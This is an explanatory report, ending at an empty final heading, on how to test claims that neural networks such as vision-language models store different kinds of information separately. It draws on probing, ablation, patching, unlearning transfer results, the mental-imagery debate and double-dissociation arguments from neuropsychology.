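# Testing claims that a neural network stores different kinds of information separately

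## What does it mean to say that a network stores two kinds of information separately?

A separation claim is the claim that one neural network stores or processes two kinds of information in different components. Researchers have made such claims about information from images and information from text, and about facts and procedures. These claims matter in practice because a company that wants to delete a fact from a model needs to know whether deleting it from one place is enough. The claims vary in strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for a weak version for evidence of a strong one.

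We will use one example throughout. Suppose we ask a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. We can name the glacier, or we can show a photograph and ask "In which country is the entity located?", as *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar et al., 2025) does. The answer is Argentina either way. The model might have a single record that the glacier is in Argentina, or it might have two, one tied to the glacier's appearance and one to its name.

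### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists, places a model's knowledge in its weights. The reason is that the question does not contain the answer, "Argentina", and only the weights carry over from one question to the next.

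Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head scores how relevant other tokens are to the current one and mixes in their information in proportion to the scores. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector to more dimensions, applies a non-linear function and reduces the result to the original size. The neurons that researchers usually single out are the units of the expanded vector. Both kinds of block add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The MLP blocks contain about two-thirds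 of the weights, by Barolo's count.

A common kind of vision-language model adds two parts before the language model. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes an image encoder that converts patches of the photograph into a sequence of visual tokens, and an adapter that projects those tokens into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them together with the text. The glacier's name therefore reaches it as tokens that appeared in its text training, while the photograph reaches it as many vectors, none of which is the name.

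*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) summarises the usual account of how models recall information to answer questions in words. MLP blocks at the entity's tokens add stored information about the entity to the vectors there, and attention heads at the point where the answer begins then extract the requested relation. In this account, storage (where the weights hold information) is distinct from access (the machinery that finds the information and brings it to the output).

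In this report, a "component" is any part of a network that one can single out and change: a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a set of weights, or a subspace. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of a layer's activations, and it may involve many neurons. The choice of component matters because two functions can share neurons and still occupy separate subspaces, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

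### Probes, ablations and patches

A probe is a small model that learns to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In its simplest form it is

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, training fits $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, here the name of a country. If the probe gets the country right on photographs that were not in its training set, the country is decodable at layer $\ell$.

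A probe's success is only weak evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds. The main reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites a warning from neuroscience about "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful decoder may recover the objects in a scene from the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. A probe can also supply the fact itself. Given enough labelled photographs of the glacier, it can learn to output "Argentina" for whatever pattern the glacier produces, even if the network never connected the two. A probe's failure is even weaker evidence, because a different probe might have succeeded. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats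 failure as a poor guide to whether information is absent.

Ablation goes further than observation because researchers remove or neutralise a component, often by setting its activations to zero, and record which abilities suffer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which are MLP neurons that each respond to one particular entity. Suppressing one makes the model fail to recall facts about that entity. The paper rightly uses the cautious term "access points" for these neurons, since suppression would have the same effect whether a neuron stored the facts itself or only gave access to facts spread over many other weights. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that interventions of this kind can also push a model outside the conditions of its training and cause odd behaviour.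 Some of the damage may therefore come from those unfamiliar conditions rather than from the loss of what the component stored.

Patching replaces an activation with one recorded from another input or layer. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields Paris, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields Rome, and runs that prompt again with the activation at one layer and one token swapped for the saved one. If the answer shifts to Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays at Rome, *PatchLens* infers that the information was elsewhere, but this doesn't necessarily follow,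 because a second copy could have kept the answer the same. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the capitals of France and Italy, where swapping activations can locate what makes the answer Rome and not Paris, but not the information that the answer should be a city.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose someone claims that the model stores its photograph knowledge and its name knowledge of landmarks separately. The claim could mean at least four things, listed below. Each meaning includes the previous ones and adds a condition.

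The weakest version of the claim is that the information can be read out at one place in the network when the question comes with a photograph and at another when it comes with a name. Evidence against this would be the same kind of probe succeeding equally well at the same layers in both cases. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes at every layer to identify the object in a picture. In three LLaVA models, which add an image encoder to an existing language model with comparatively little further training, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well from the start. A name is present in the tokens from the first layer, so a difference in readout is plausible for the LLaVA models and much less so for the other two. But readout can differ even if nothing else does. The glacier's country might be readable at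 the image tokens in some middle layer but play no further part, in which case the model would still answer Argentina if the information were erased there.

The damage claim is the further claim that removing one component harms answers to photograph questions and spares answers to name questions, while removing another does the reverse, a pattern known as double dissociation. It would be false if every ablation that harmed the photograph answers harmed the name answers to the same degree. Yet selective damage can also occur when the model has only one record. If the adapter is cut, the model can no longer answer from photographs but still answers from names. If the word vectors for "Perito Moreno" are scrambled, the model can't answer the name question but may still answer the photograph question. Both results would occur even if the model stored the glacier's country only once, in an MLP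 block that both routes reach.

To say that a network stores two kinds of knowledge separately is to say that different weights hold them, so that there are two records rather than one record that can be reached by two routes. Strong evidence against this claim would be that changing the record through one route also changes the answer obtained through the other.

A model can perform better on one kind of question than another whether or not it stores the two kinds of information separately. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven models the same questions about landmarks such as Stonehenge, foods and other things, presenting each subject either by name or by picture. They kept only the questions for which the model could identify the picture and could answer correctly when given the picture and name together. On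 these, the models averaged 84.7% by name and 42.05% by picture. It looks like the models had the facts but often failed to retrieve them from a picture. However, a model with separate stores for names and pictures would produce the same scores if about half the facts were missing from the visual store.

To find the cause, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each block contributed to correct answers. In the text-only language models, early blocks were active at the tokens of the name and later blocks at the last token. In the LLaVA models, answering from pictures, only the later blocks were active. Their explanation is that the model recognises the glacier in its middle layers, after the computation has passed the early MLP blocks that would have supplied Argentina. To test this, they took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its text-only parent got right, and patched the parent's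 early MLP outputs into the LLaVA run. On average, this recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they patched at random positions.

So the early blocks may hold facts that the model uses when given a name but makes little use of when given a photograph. Damaging those blocks would then mainly affect questions that use names, even though the model doesn't store separate facts for names and photographs. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the estimates of each block's contribution came from questions that the LLaVA models had answered correctly. Those models were getting some facts from pictures with little help from the early blocks, and their later weights may hold copies of some facts.

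Changing what a model knows is a more direct test. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4b the names of 100 invented people, using either pictures alone or written descriptions alone. The model could partly recall in one form what it had learned in the other, and it did better when it learned from pictures and was tested on text than the reverse. Nothing would have transferred if the two forms had been stored entirely separately. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget facts about 250 real people, landmarks and other entities, using either text alone or text with a picture, and then asked for the facts in both forms. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-8B and the forgetting method that removed the most.

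| Forgetting through | Asked by | Facts to forget, before → after | Facts to keep, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Picture | 82.6% → 45.2% | 80.8% → 66.1% |
| Pictures | Name | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.3% → 69.8% |
| Text | Name | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.3% → 67.4% |
| Text | Picture | 82.6% → 71.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% |

The column of facts to keep, which concern related entities, helps distinguish transfer from general damage. After forgetting through pictures, scores on name questions fell 22 points for the targets and 12.5 for the related entities, so something specific to the targets had carried across. After forgetting through text, scores on picture questions fell 11.6 points for the targets and 11.9 for the related entities, so the apparent transfer in that direction is no larger than the general damage. These results don't fit two completely separate stores or one store with a single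 shared route, but they would fit a shared store with partly separate access. However, Liu and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves a fact while leaving the fact itself in place, which weakens any conclusion about storage.

The strongest claim is that different weights hold the two records and that the records also differ in format, with one picture-like and the other sentence-like. It would count against this claim if patching the activation that carries "Argentina" from the name run into the photograph run worked just as well as the photograph run's own activation, and the same held in reverse. Separate storage does not guarantee separate formats. For example, a model could have one set of weights for photographs and another for names, both of which write the identical vector for Argentina into the residual stream.

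Evidence about the format of a network's inputs is easy to mistake for evidence about the format of its stored information. In LLaVA models, image vectors are not aligned with word vectors when they enter the language model, and become aligned only gradually in deeper layers. This describes how the model represents a picture of a glacier as input, but doesn't show how its weights store which country the glacier is in.

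### When evidence constrains a claim

Here, a claim is empirically constrained if it rules out some result that could have occurred and at least one serious alternative predicts something different. The claim "The model uses visual knowledge for photographs and verbal knowledge for names" rules out nothing because it is compatible with any pattern of right and wrong answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up an older complaint that explanations of this sort redescribe behaviour in a way that could not be refuted. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes testable predictions in its definition of a valid mechanistic explanation.

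The prediction "Deleting the glacier's country by name will leave the photograph answer untouched" rules out a possible result, and the hypothesis of one shared store predicts that result, provided that the deletion reaches the store. A prediction must conflict with a serious alternative because otherwise it could succeed without favoring two stores over one. For example, someone who believes in two stores can correctly predict that cutting the adapter will ruin the photograph answers, but everyone who believes in one store predicts the same thing.

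Some alternatives to a claim are redescriptions, which differ from it only in wording. We can translate every state and intervention in a redescription into the terms of the original claim, so no experiment can distinguish the two. A rival account predicts a different result for at least one possible experiment.

Two explanations may differ only in wording if one calls an MLP block a lookup table and the other calls it an associative memory. But if they place the same lookup in different layers, they imply different effects from ablating those layers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Causal abstraction is a formal way to check whether an algorithm matches a network. It maps the network's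 states to the algorithm's variables and requires interventions on both to have matching effects.

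## Can behaviour alone show whether information is held as pictures or as statements?

In the 1970s, psychologists argued over what a mental image is. People who think of their living room often report something like seeing it, but this doesn't show how the mind encodes the room. In 1971 Allan Paivio had proposed the dual-code theory, in which the mind has two linked codes, one visual and one verbal. Someone who knows the Perito Moreno Glacier would have a picture of a wall of ice linked to a string of words about Argentina. In 1973 Zenon Pylyshyn argued for a propositional theory, in which a single, more abstract code resembles neither pictures nor words and serves for both. The same person would then have one abstract record of the glacier, and both the sight of it and its name would lead to that record.

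The evidence consisted almost entirely of people's answers and how long they took to give them. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that such behavioural evidence could not settle the dispute, because a theorist on either side can always build a model that behaves exactly like the other side's.

### Pictures and propositions

Anderson defines a proposition as abstract, either true or false, and subject to rules about which combinations are well formed. Because it is abstract, a sentence and its Spanish translation can express the same proposition. He defines a picture as a spatial array of dots, each with a colour and an intensity.

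Pylyshyn made two main arguments against the view that people store information as pictures. The first was that when people forget part of a scene, they tend to lose a meaningful item, such as the light fixture in the dining room, whereas a damaged photograph would lose a patch containing parts of several items. The second was that people can describe what they picture and picture what they read, which he thought required a common format between pictures and words.

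Anderson rejected both complaints. A mind could cut a scene into overlapping small pictures and attach words to each, so that forgetting one picture would remove something meaningful. He sketched a chess position this way, with the phrase "knight attacks king" attached to one part of the board. As for translation, if getting from pictures to words requires a third code, getting from pictures to that third code requires a fourth, and so on. At some point the mind must therefore translate directly.

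The evidence for pictures came mostly from response times. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found in 1971 that when people compare two figures at different angles, their response time rises in a straight line with the angle between the figures, as if people were turning one figure in their mind. Stephen Kosslyn found that people take longer to confirm a detail of an imagined object when they imagine the object small. Paivio found that people decide faster which of two things, such as a lamp and a zebra, is larger when their sizes differ more.

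A propositional model can produce all of this. It can activate fewer propositions for an object that a person imagines small, and it can include sizes as numbers. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz called such assumptions ad hoc. Anderson replied that their own assumptions were no less ad hoc, since nothing about pictures as such requires a small one to have less detail.

### How one theory can mimic another

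Nobody can test a representation by itself. A grid of dots predicts nothing until a theorist adds processes that fill it, change it and read an answer from it. Anderson therefore treats a theory as a representation together with three processes. Encoding, $E$, turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal state. A transformation, $T$, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, $D$, turns an internal state into a response. If the transformation runs $n$ times, the response is

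$$R = D\,T^{\,n}E(S),$$

where the process furthest to the right acts first.

Suppose this is a picture theory and we want a propositional theory that behaves identically. We need a map $f$ that gives every picture its own propositional description, never the same description for two pictures, so that an inverse map $f^{-1}$ leads back. Both maps must be computable. The propositional theory then uses

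$$E^* = f\,E, \qquad T^* = f\,T f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D f^{-1}.$$

So $T^*$ turns the description back into a picture, transforms the picture and describes the result. Putting the starred processes together gives

$$D^*(T^*)^n E^*(S) = D f^{-1}\,(f\,T f^{-1})^n f\,E(S) = D\,T^{\,n}E(S),$$

because every $f^{-1}$ cancels the $f$ beside it. The two theories give the same response to every stimulus, and they pass through matching states in the same order.

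The construction fails if the new representation loses a distinction that the old one makes. Kosslyn and Pomerantz compared a map of cities with a chart of the distances between them. A map and its mirror image give the same chart, so a theory based on the chart cannot mimic one in which people know east from west. Anderson thought that the pictures and propositions in this dispute avoided this problem, because everyone agreed that propositions could express all the information in a picture.

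The formula specifies only the result that $T^*$ must produce. Drawing a picture at every step may seem to defeat the purpose of a propositional theory, but there may be a simpler way to produce the same result.

### The rotated letter R

In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter, such as an R, and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. The picture model represents the letter as a matrix of ones and zeros that mark filled and empty squares. It turns the matrix by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored R and answers "normal" if the match is close enough.

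The propositional model uses a list of statements that divide the R into six segments and give each segment's shape and length and the angles between segments. One statement places the letter's centre where the stem meets the middle bar, and five more give the direction from the centre to each of the other points. The values for the upright R below are Anderson's, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

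| Point | Upright R | R tilted 30° anticlockwise | Upright mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90° | 120° | 90° |
| Start of the curve | 63° | 93° | 117° |
| End of the curve | 0° | 30° | 180° |
| Foot of the stem | 270° | 300° | 270° |
| Foot of the leg | 315° | 345° | 225° |

Turning the letter changes only these five angles in the list. The propositional model can therefore "rotate" the R by subtracting a few degrees from each angle, without drawing anything. It then compares the results with the stored angles and detects a mirror image because three of the five don't match.

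Suppose that each step covers 5°. A letter with a 30° tilt needs six steps in either model, and one with a 120° tilt needs 24. For a tilt of $\theta$ and steps of size $\delta$, the response time in both models is

$$\text{RT}(\theta) = t_E + \frac{\theta}{\delta}\,t_T + t_D,$$

where $t_E$, $t_T$ and $t_D$ are the times for encoding, one step of rotation and the decision. This is the straight line that Shepard and Metzler found. The agreement depends on giving the two models equal step times, and where $T^*$ really does have to draw and redescribe a picture, it must do so fast enough to keep up. Anderson admits that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, but he did not think anyone had that knowledge.

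Gradual rotation is an extra assumption in both picture-based and propositional models. Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that nothing in a propositional model requires a letter to turn gradually, since the model could turn it by 180° at once by swapping left with right and up with down. But nothing in a picture-based model requires gradual rotation either, since a computer can work out where each dot lands after a half-turn as easily as after one degree.

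An experimenter who can only present stimuli and record answers and response times cannot tell the two models apart. They are still rival accounts, not two descriptions of the same mechanism, because changing their internals would have different effects. Blanking the top right quarter of the matrix would remove the curve from an upright R, but the leg from an R turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Deleting the statement about the curve would remove the curve at every tilt.

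### What might break the tie

Anderson allowed that parsimony might show whether there are two codes, though not what they are like, and that decisive physiological data could change the conclusion entirely.

If the mind has a single abstract code, memory for faces and memory for sentences should follow the same laws. If experiments kept finding different laws, the single-code theory would need more and more exceptions, and two codes would become the simpler explanation. Findings at the time were mixed. Work by Lynn Cooper suggested that complexity slows the matching of verbal material but not of shapes. Anderson and a colleague found that faces and verbal descriptions interfered with each other in memory, and that interference followed similar principles for both. Even clear evidence for two codes would not show that one is picture-like, because the mimicry argument applies to each code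 separately.

Efficiency, unlike parsimony, favoured having several codes. The programming language LISP started with only lists, but programmers later added arrays and text strings because some work was too slow with lists alone. By analogy, Anderson found the idea that the mind has three codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information, quite compelling. But minds are not always efficient. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher Buller cites an experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. Response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it, so people apparently searched the whole list even after finding the digit.

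Physiological evidence could in principle answer the question better than behaviour can. Anderson thought that if researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that corresponded to the object a person was imagining, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain encodes pictures. He considered such a discovery unlikely. Others cited evidence that the right hemisphere does better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, which suggested that the right stores pictures and the left stores words. Anderson was unimpressed, because both hemispheres could hold propositions, with those about visual matters on the right, or they could hold different procedures that work on the same data.

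The results of an experiment by Karalyn Patterson and John Bradshaw (1975) are better explained by the brain's hemispheres using different procedures than by their storing different kinds of information. People memorised faces under identical conditions and then compared them with new ones. When the faces were easy to tell apart, people did better with faces in the left half of their vision, which goes first to the right hemisphere. When the faces were hard to tell apart, they did better with faces in the right half. Separate storage of visual memories would not explain this switch, since people memorised the same kind of material in both tasks.

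Researchers who study neural networks do not face Anderson's practical obstacle, because they can record and change activations directly. But more than one account can still fit the results of those interventions.

### Two replies

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions and listed five fallacies. One is the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the competing theories. This is a fair criticism of any general claim that experiments cannot separate picture theories from propositional ones. For example, a coarse grid fills the same squares for two letters whose legs differ in length by less than the width of a square, while propositions can record the two lengths. If people can tell the letters apart from memory, that grid is wrong, but a picture theorist can respond with a finer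 one. The objection therefore works against fully specified theories, which Anderson agreed experiments can refute.

Hayes-Roth also denied that propositional models deserve equal credibility just because they can account for the data behind image models. This objection has some merit, since a theory that predicts a result usually deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. Anderson answered that the credit belongs to the representation and its processes together. He seems to be right about rotation, because the picture theorists got the straight-line relation between response time and angle by assuming gradual turning, and a matrix does not require gradual turning.

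Still, differences in representation can affect performance once we fix how long each operation takes. A machine that updates angles one after another takes longer to turn a letter with more points, whereas one that turns a matrix takes the same time however many strokes the letter has. Comparing how long a machine takes to turn simple and complex letters might therefore reveal which format it uses.

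Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, used complexity in this way. He accepted that a theorist can trade representation against process to fit one experiment, but argued that the trade costs generality. A process that fits only one finding is ad hoc, and physicists could likewise save a wrong account of mass by adjusting their account of force. He then derived a prediction from the idea that people rotate a whole image in a single operation that biology fixes. Write response time as

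$$\text{RT} = a + b\,\theta.$$

If people rotate a mental picture, a harder comparison after the rotation can increase $a$ but should leave $b$, the time per degree, unchanged. The complexity of the figure shouldn't change $b$ either, though this is a less decisive test. If people work through a structured description instead, $b$ can vary with both the difficulty of the comparison and the complexity of the figure.

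In Pylyshyn's first experiment, 13 people each completed 512 trials after practice. They saw a figure made of lines and a simpler shape tilted by 0°, 35°, 70° or 105°, and judged whether the shape was part of the figure. A second experiment varied how naturally the shape stood out as a part of the figure. Across both experiments, the time per degree of tilt changed with practice, the figure and the comparison, and people seemed to rotate faster when the shape was a more natural part. Pylyshyn concluded that people process the figure piece by piece.

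This is good evidence against whole-image rotation at a fixed rate. It is much weaker evidence against pictures, because people could also turn a picture piece by piece, and Anderson's construction shows how to build a picture model that matches Pylyshyn's at every step. Pylyshyn had also changed the question to whether the process is analogue, by which he meant that biology carries it out directly, without rules or knowledge. A picture stored as a grid would fail that test if people altered it piece by piece.

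Buller clarifies what timing can show. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. A computer that adds $n$ to a result and one that adds $2n - n$ are only weakly equivalent, and the second might take longer because it does extra arithmetic. Anderson's picture and propositional models are strongly equivalent, so they take the same number of steps and timing can't distinguish them by step count.

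Buller goes further and argues that processing times can favour one computational theory over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. This link matters because the number of steps predicts how long a process takes only if the same kind of step always takes about the same time, and there is no reason to expect that if the brain carries out the step differently each time. If Buller is right, Pylyshyn's timing argument depends on physiological evidence, which Anderson had left room for.

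### Imagery tasks for language models

The debate has returned because language models can now do tasks that psychologists designed to require mental pictures. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) extends a test that Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published in 1989. A typical item asks the subject to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The extended test uses 12 of the original items and adds 48 new ones, so that models could not simply recall the answers from training.

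McCarty and Morales gave the items as text to a range of models, and as audio recordings to 100 people, who each did 15 items without drawing. Another 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended shape, on a scale from 1 to 5, and McCarty and Morales's own ratings counted for half of the final score. People averaged 2.85, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.65, GPT-5 3.35 and o3-Pro 3.31. McCarty and Morales also count o3, at 3.13, among the models that beat people, but its p-value of .0067 is above the .0028 threshold they had set to allow for multiple comparisons. All the models with openly available weights did worse than people.

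McCarty and Morales suggest that language alone may be enough for the task. The scores show that a system can succeed without receiving or producing a picture, but not what its activations are like in between. The developers of the best models disclose little about their design, and a network could turn the words into something like a grid and read the answer from it. McCarty and Morales note that even models trained only on text can develop internal spatial layouts. The clearest evidence for purely propositional imagery would be a model that succeeds without any training on images, but the text-only Qwen 3 scored 1.58. That failure isn't evidence that the task requires pictures either, since Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, scored 1.99, a difference that was not statistically significant.

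Two further results are suggestive but have other explanations. GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal written reasoning to 3.35 with a lot of it, which McCarty and Morales take as a sign that language contributes. But longer reasoning also allows more computation, whatever its format. When o3 had to generate an image at each step, its score fell to 2.77. This may be evidence that o3 doesn't think in pictures, since drawing might be expected to help a system that does. But image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, which could also account for the drop.

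The human data are no easier to interpret. One participant reported no mental imagery and had the fifth-highest score of the 100. This person may have reasoned in words, or may have had picture-like representations without being conscious of them.

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, found that models did much worse when the problems came as pictures. Their five kinds of puzzle involve fitting shapes together, folding hinged shapes, working out where the holes are in folded paper, sliding tiles and moving cars out of the way of a red one. Each kind has five difficulty levels, with 30 puzzles per level. At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance. Five doctoral students, two of them authors, solved over 60% of the hardest car puzzles within 30 seconds each. Unlike GPT-5 on the letter task, GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from longer reasoning on the car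 puzzles, although it used 13 times as many tokens.

Much of the contrast with the letter task probably comes from how the problem is presented. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture of the car puzzle with a list of each car's position, size and direction, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 performed about as well as people did with the picture. So the models could do the planning but had trouble getting usable information from the image. Similarly, Ashok and colleagues found that models answer far more questions about a landmark from its name than from its photograph. Neither gap shows whether a model holds information as pictures or as statements. A model could convert coordinates into a spatial layout, and a model that can hold information as pictures could still fail to extract the right information from an image.

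Visual aids rarely helped. Models that generated images while reasoning often did worse than related models that wrote only text. Replacing the generated images with correct ones improved results, greatly for fitting shapes together, but on some tasks the models still did not reliably beat chance. Zeller and colleagues infer that the models make mistakes both in generating images and in using them. However, an image that a model generates and then takes as input is closer to a sketch on paper than to a mental image.

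Latent visual tokens are a better approximation. A model generates these vectors while it reasons, and training ties them to images, but the model doesn't draw anything. Zeller and colleagues trained two such systems on the car puzzle, each with and without the tokens. Of the 30 puzzles at the third level, one system solved 2 with the tokens and 7 without them, and the other solved 15 with them and 13 without. The tokens brought no consistent benefit, but the versions without them may still have formed picture-like states in their ordinary activations.

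The strongest apparent evidence for two separate stores comes from comparing the moves in a model's images with the moves in its text. Even at the easiest level, about half of the car puzzles that a model solved were solved in only one of the two ways. But a single record of the puzzle, with separate error-prone processes for drawing and writing, could produce the same pattern. If each process solved half of the puzzles and their errors were independent, two-thirds of the solved puzzles would be solved in only one way.

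## If damage to one part spares one ability and harms another, are there two stores?

Psychologists drew conclusions about the mind from brain injuries long before anyone could ablate part of a language model. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) credits Hans-Lukas Teuber with introducing the central idea, the double dissociation, in 1955. It later became one of the main tools of cognitive neuropsychology, which uses patients' deficits to work out how healthy minds are organised.

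### Single and double dissociations

Suppose we remove component A from a vision-language model, put it back, and then remove component B. Each time, we test the model on facts about landmarks, using photographs for half the questions and names for the other half. These scores are invented:

| | Photograph questions | Name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| A removed | 40% | 85% |
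| B removed | 88% | 45% |

If we had removed only A, we would have a single dissociation, in which damage harms one ability much more than another. This would not show that A holds what the model knows from photographs, because photograph questions may be harder. Suppose all the questions rely on the same 100 neurons, and photograph questions need 80 of them while name questions need 40. Destroying any 50 would then ruin the photograph answers and spare the name answers. The psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. That pattern does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

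The result for B rules out this explanation, because if photograph questions were just harder, no lesion should spare them and harm name questions. Psychologists have found similar pairs of patients. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites a patient, KT, who could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual spelling rules. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that readers have one route that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules.

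However, some pairs of opposite results are compatible with a single resource. Here are invented scores for mild and severe damage to one component, C:

| Damage to C | Photograph questions | Name questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Mild | 90% | 70% |
| Severe | 20% | 50% |

The model does better on photographs after mild damage and better on names after severe damage. This could happen if accuracy on photographs changes little after a small loss and then drops sharply, while accuracy on names declines steadily. Shallice solved this by comparing the two lesions on each task instead of the two tasks after each lesion. One lesion must leave the model better on the first task and worse on the second than the other lesion does. A and B meet this condition, but the two degrees of damage to C do not, because the model does better on both tasks after mild damage than after severe damage.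 If both tasks depend on one resource, the lesion that leaves more of it can't produce a lower score on either.

### Networks that dissociate without separate stores

A crossover like the one between A and B rules out a single resource, but it doesn't show that there are two stores. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a network that reads words aloud by first deriving their meanings. A direct pathway turns letters into a rough set of features of meaning. A loop of "clean-up" units then refines this set until it matches the meaning of a word the network has learned. Every connection helps process both concrete and abstract words.

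Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words in this network, so the loop can often repair a poor first output for them. Abstract words depend more on the direct pathway. Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely harmed abstract words and partly spared concrete words, while removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. Patients can show the same contrast. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

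Damage to different components of Plaut's network has opposite effects on the two kinds of words, but the network doesn't store the two kinds separately, because it has no connections reserved for either.

Bullinaria accepts these results but disputes that they are a counterexample. He and Nick Chater had argued that a large enough network without modules can produce only single dissociations. He points out that the two damaged places in Plaut's network contribute to the two kinds of words to different degrees, and that damage to each place has the effect his account predicts. The only remaining disagreement is whether to call these places modules, which doesn't change the predicted effect of any lesion. Bullinaria suggests that researchers avoid the word.

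Chance can produce dissociations even in a network with a single route. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) argues that the apparent dissociations in such a network are just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that random lesions of a given size harm two abilities equally on average, and that the difference between the two scores follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 2.3% of lesions will favour one ability by more than 20 points, and another 2.3% will favour the other. Someone who made 1,000 lesions would find about 23 such cases in each direction, and could present one of each as a double dissociation.

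This is a serious problem for research on patients, because the most striking cases attract the most attention. Plaut had a similar worry about studies of single patients, since lesions of equal size in his network varied in their effects. The problem is easier to deal with in an artificial network, where researchers can make many random lesions and check whether the effect of a targeted lesion falls outside the range of effects the random ones produce.

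Bullinaria and Chater, in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether the double dissociations seen in small networks would also appear in larger ones. Bullinaria's later review explains why they mostly don't. The networks learned regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular items, which don't. Damage to a small network could destroy its performance on either kind while sparing the other. In larger networks the double dissociations disappeared, and damage consistently harmed performance on irregular items more.

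The difference comes from how much each unit matters. If hidden unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and connects to output unit $i$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution relative to the output unit's total input is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}a_k}.$$

Positive and negative contributions from hidden units partly cancel, so one unit's contribution can be larger than the total, and losing that unit can reverse the output. In Bullinaria's example, many contributions were larger than the total when the network had 30 hidden units, but very few were when it had 100. He warns that avoiding such artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

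Even in a large network, a crossover is not completely safe evidence of two stores. Bullinaria produced one in a network with 100 hidden units by showing it the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage destroyed mostly irregular ones. To get this result, he also had to combine two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. This took careful balancing, but irregularity and frequency are also confounded in English, where irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

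A network can show opposite deficits without damage to two different places. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one network to produce the past tense of English verbs. The undamaged network got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. When they left the connections alone but hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, much as poor hearing would, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right. The second deficit came from the training data, since no part of the network was missing.

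### A stricter test

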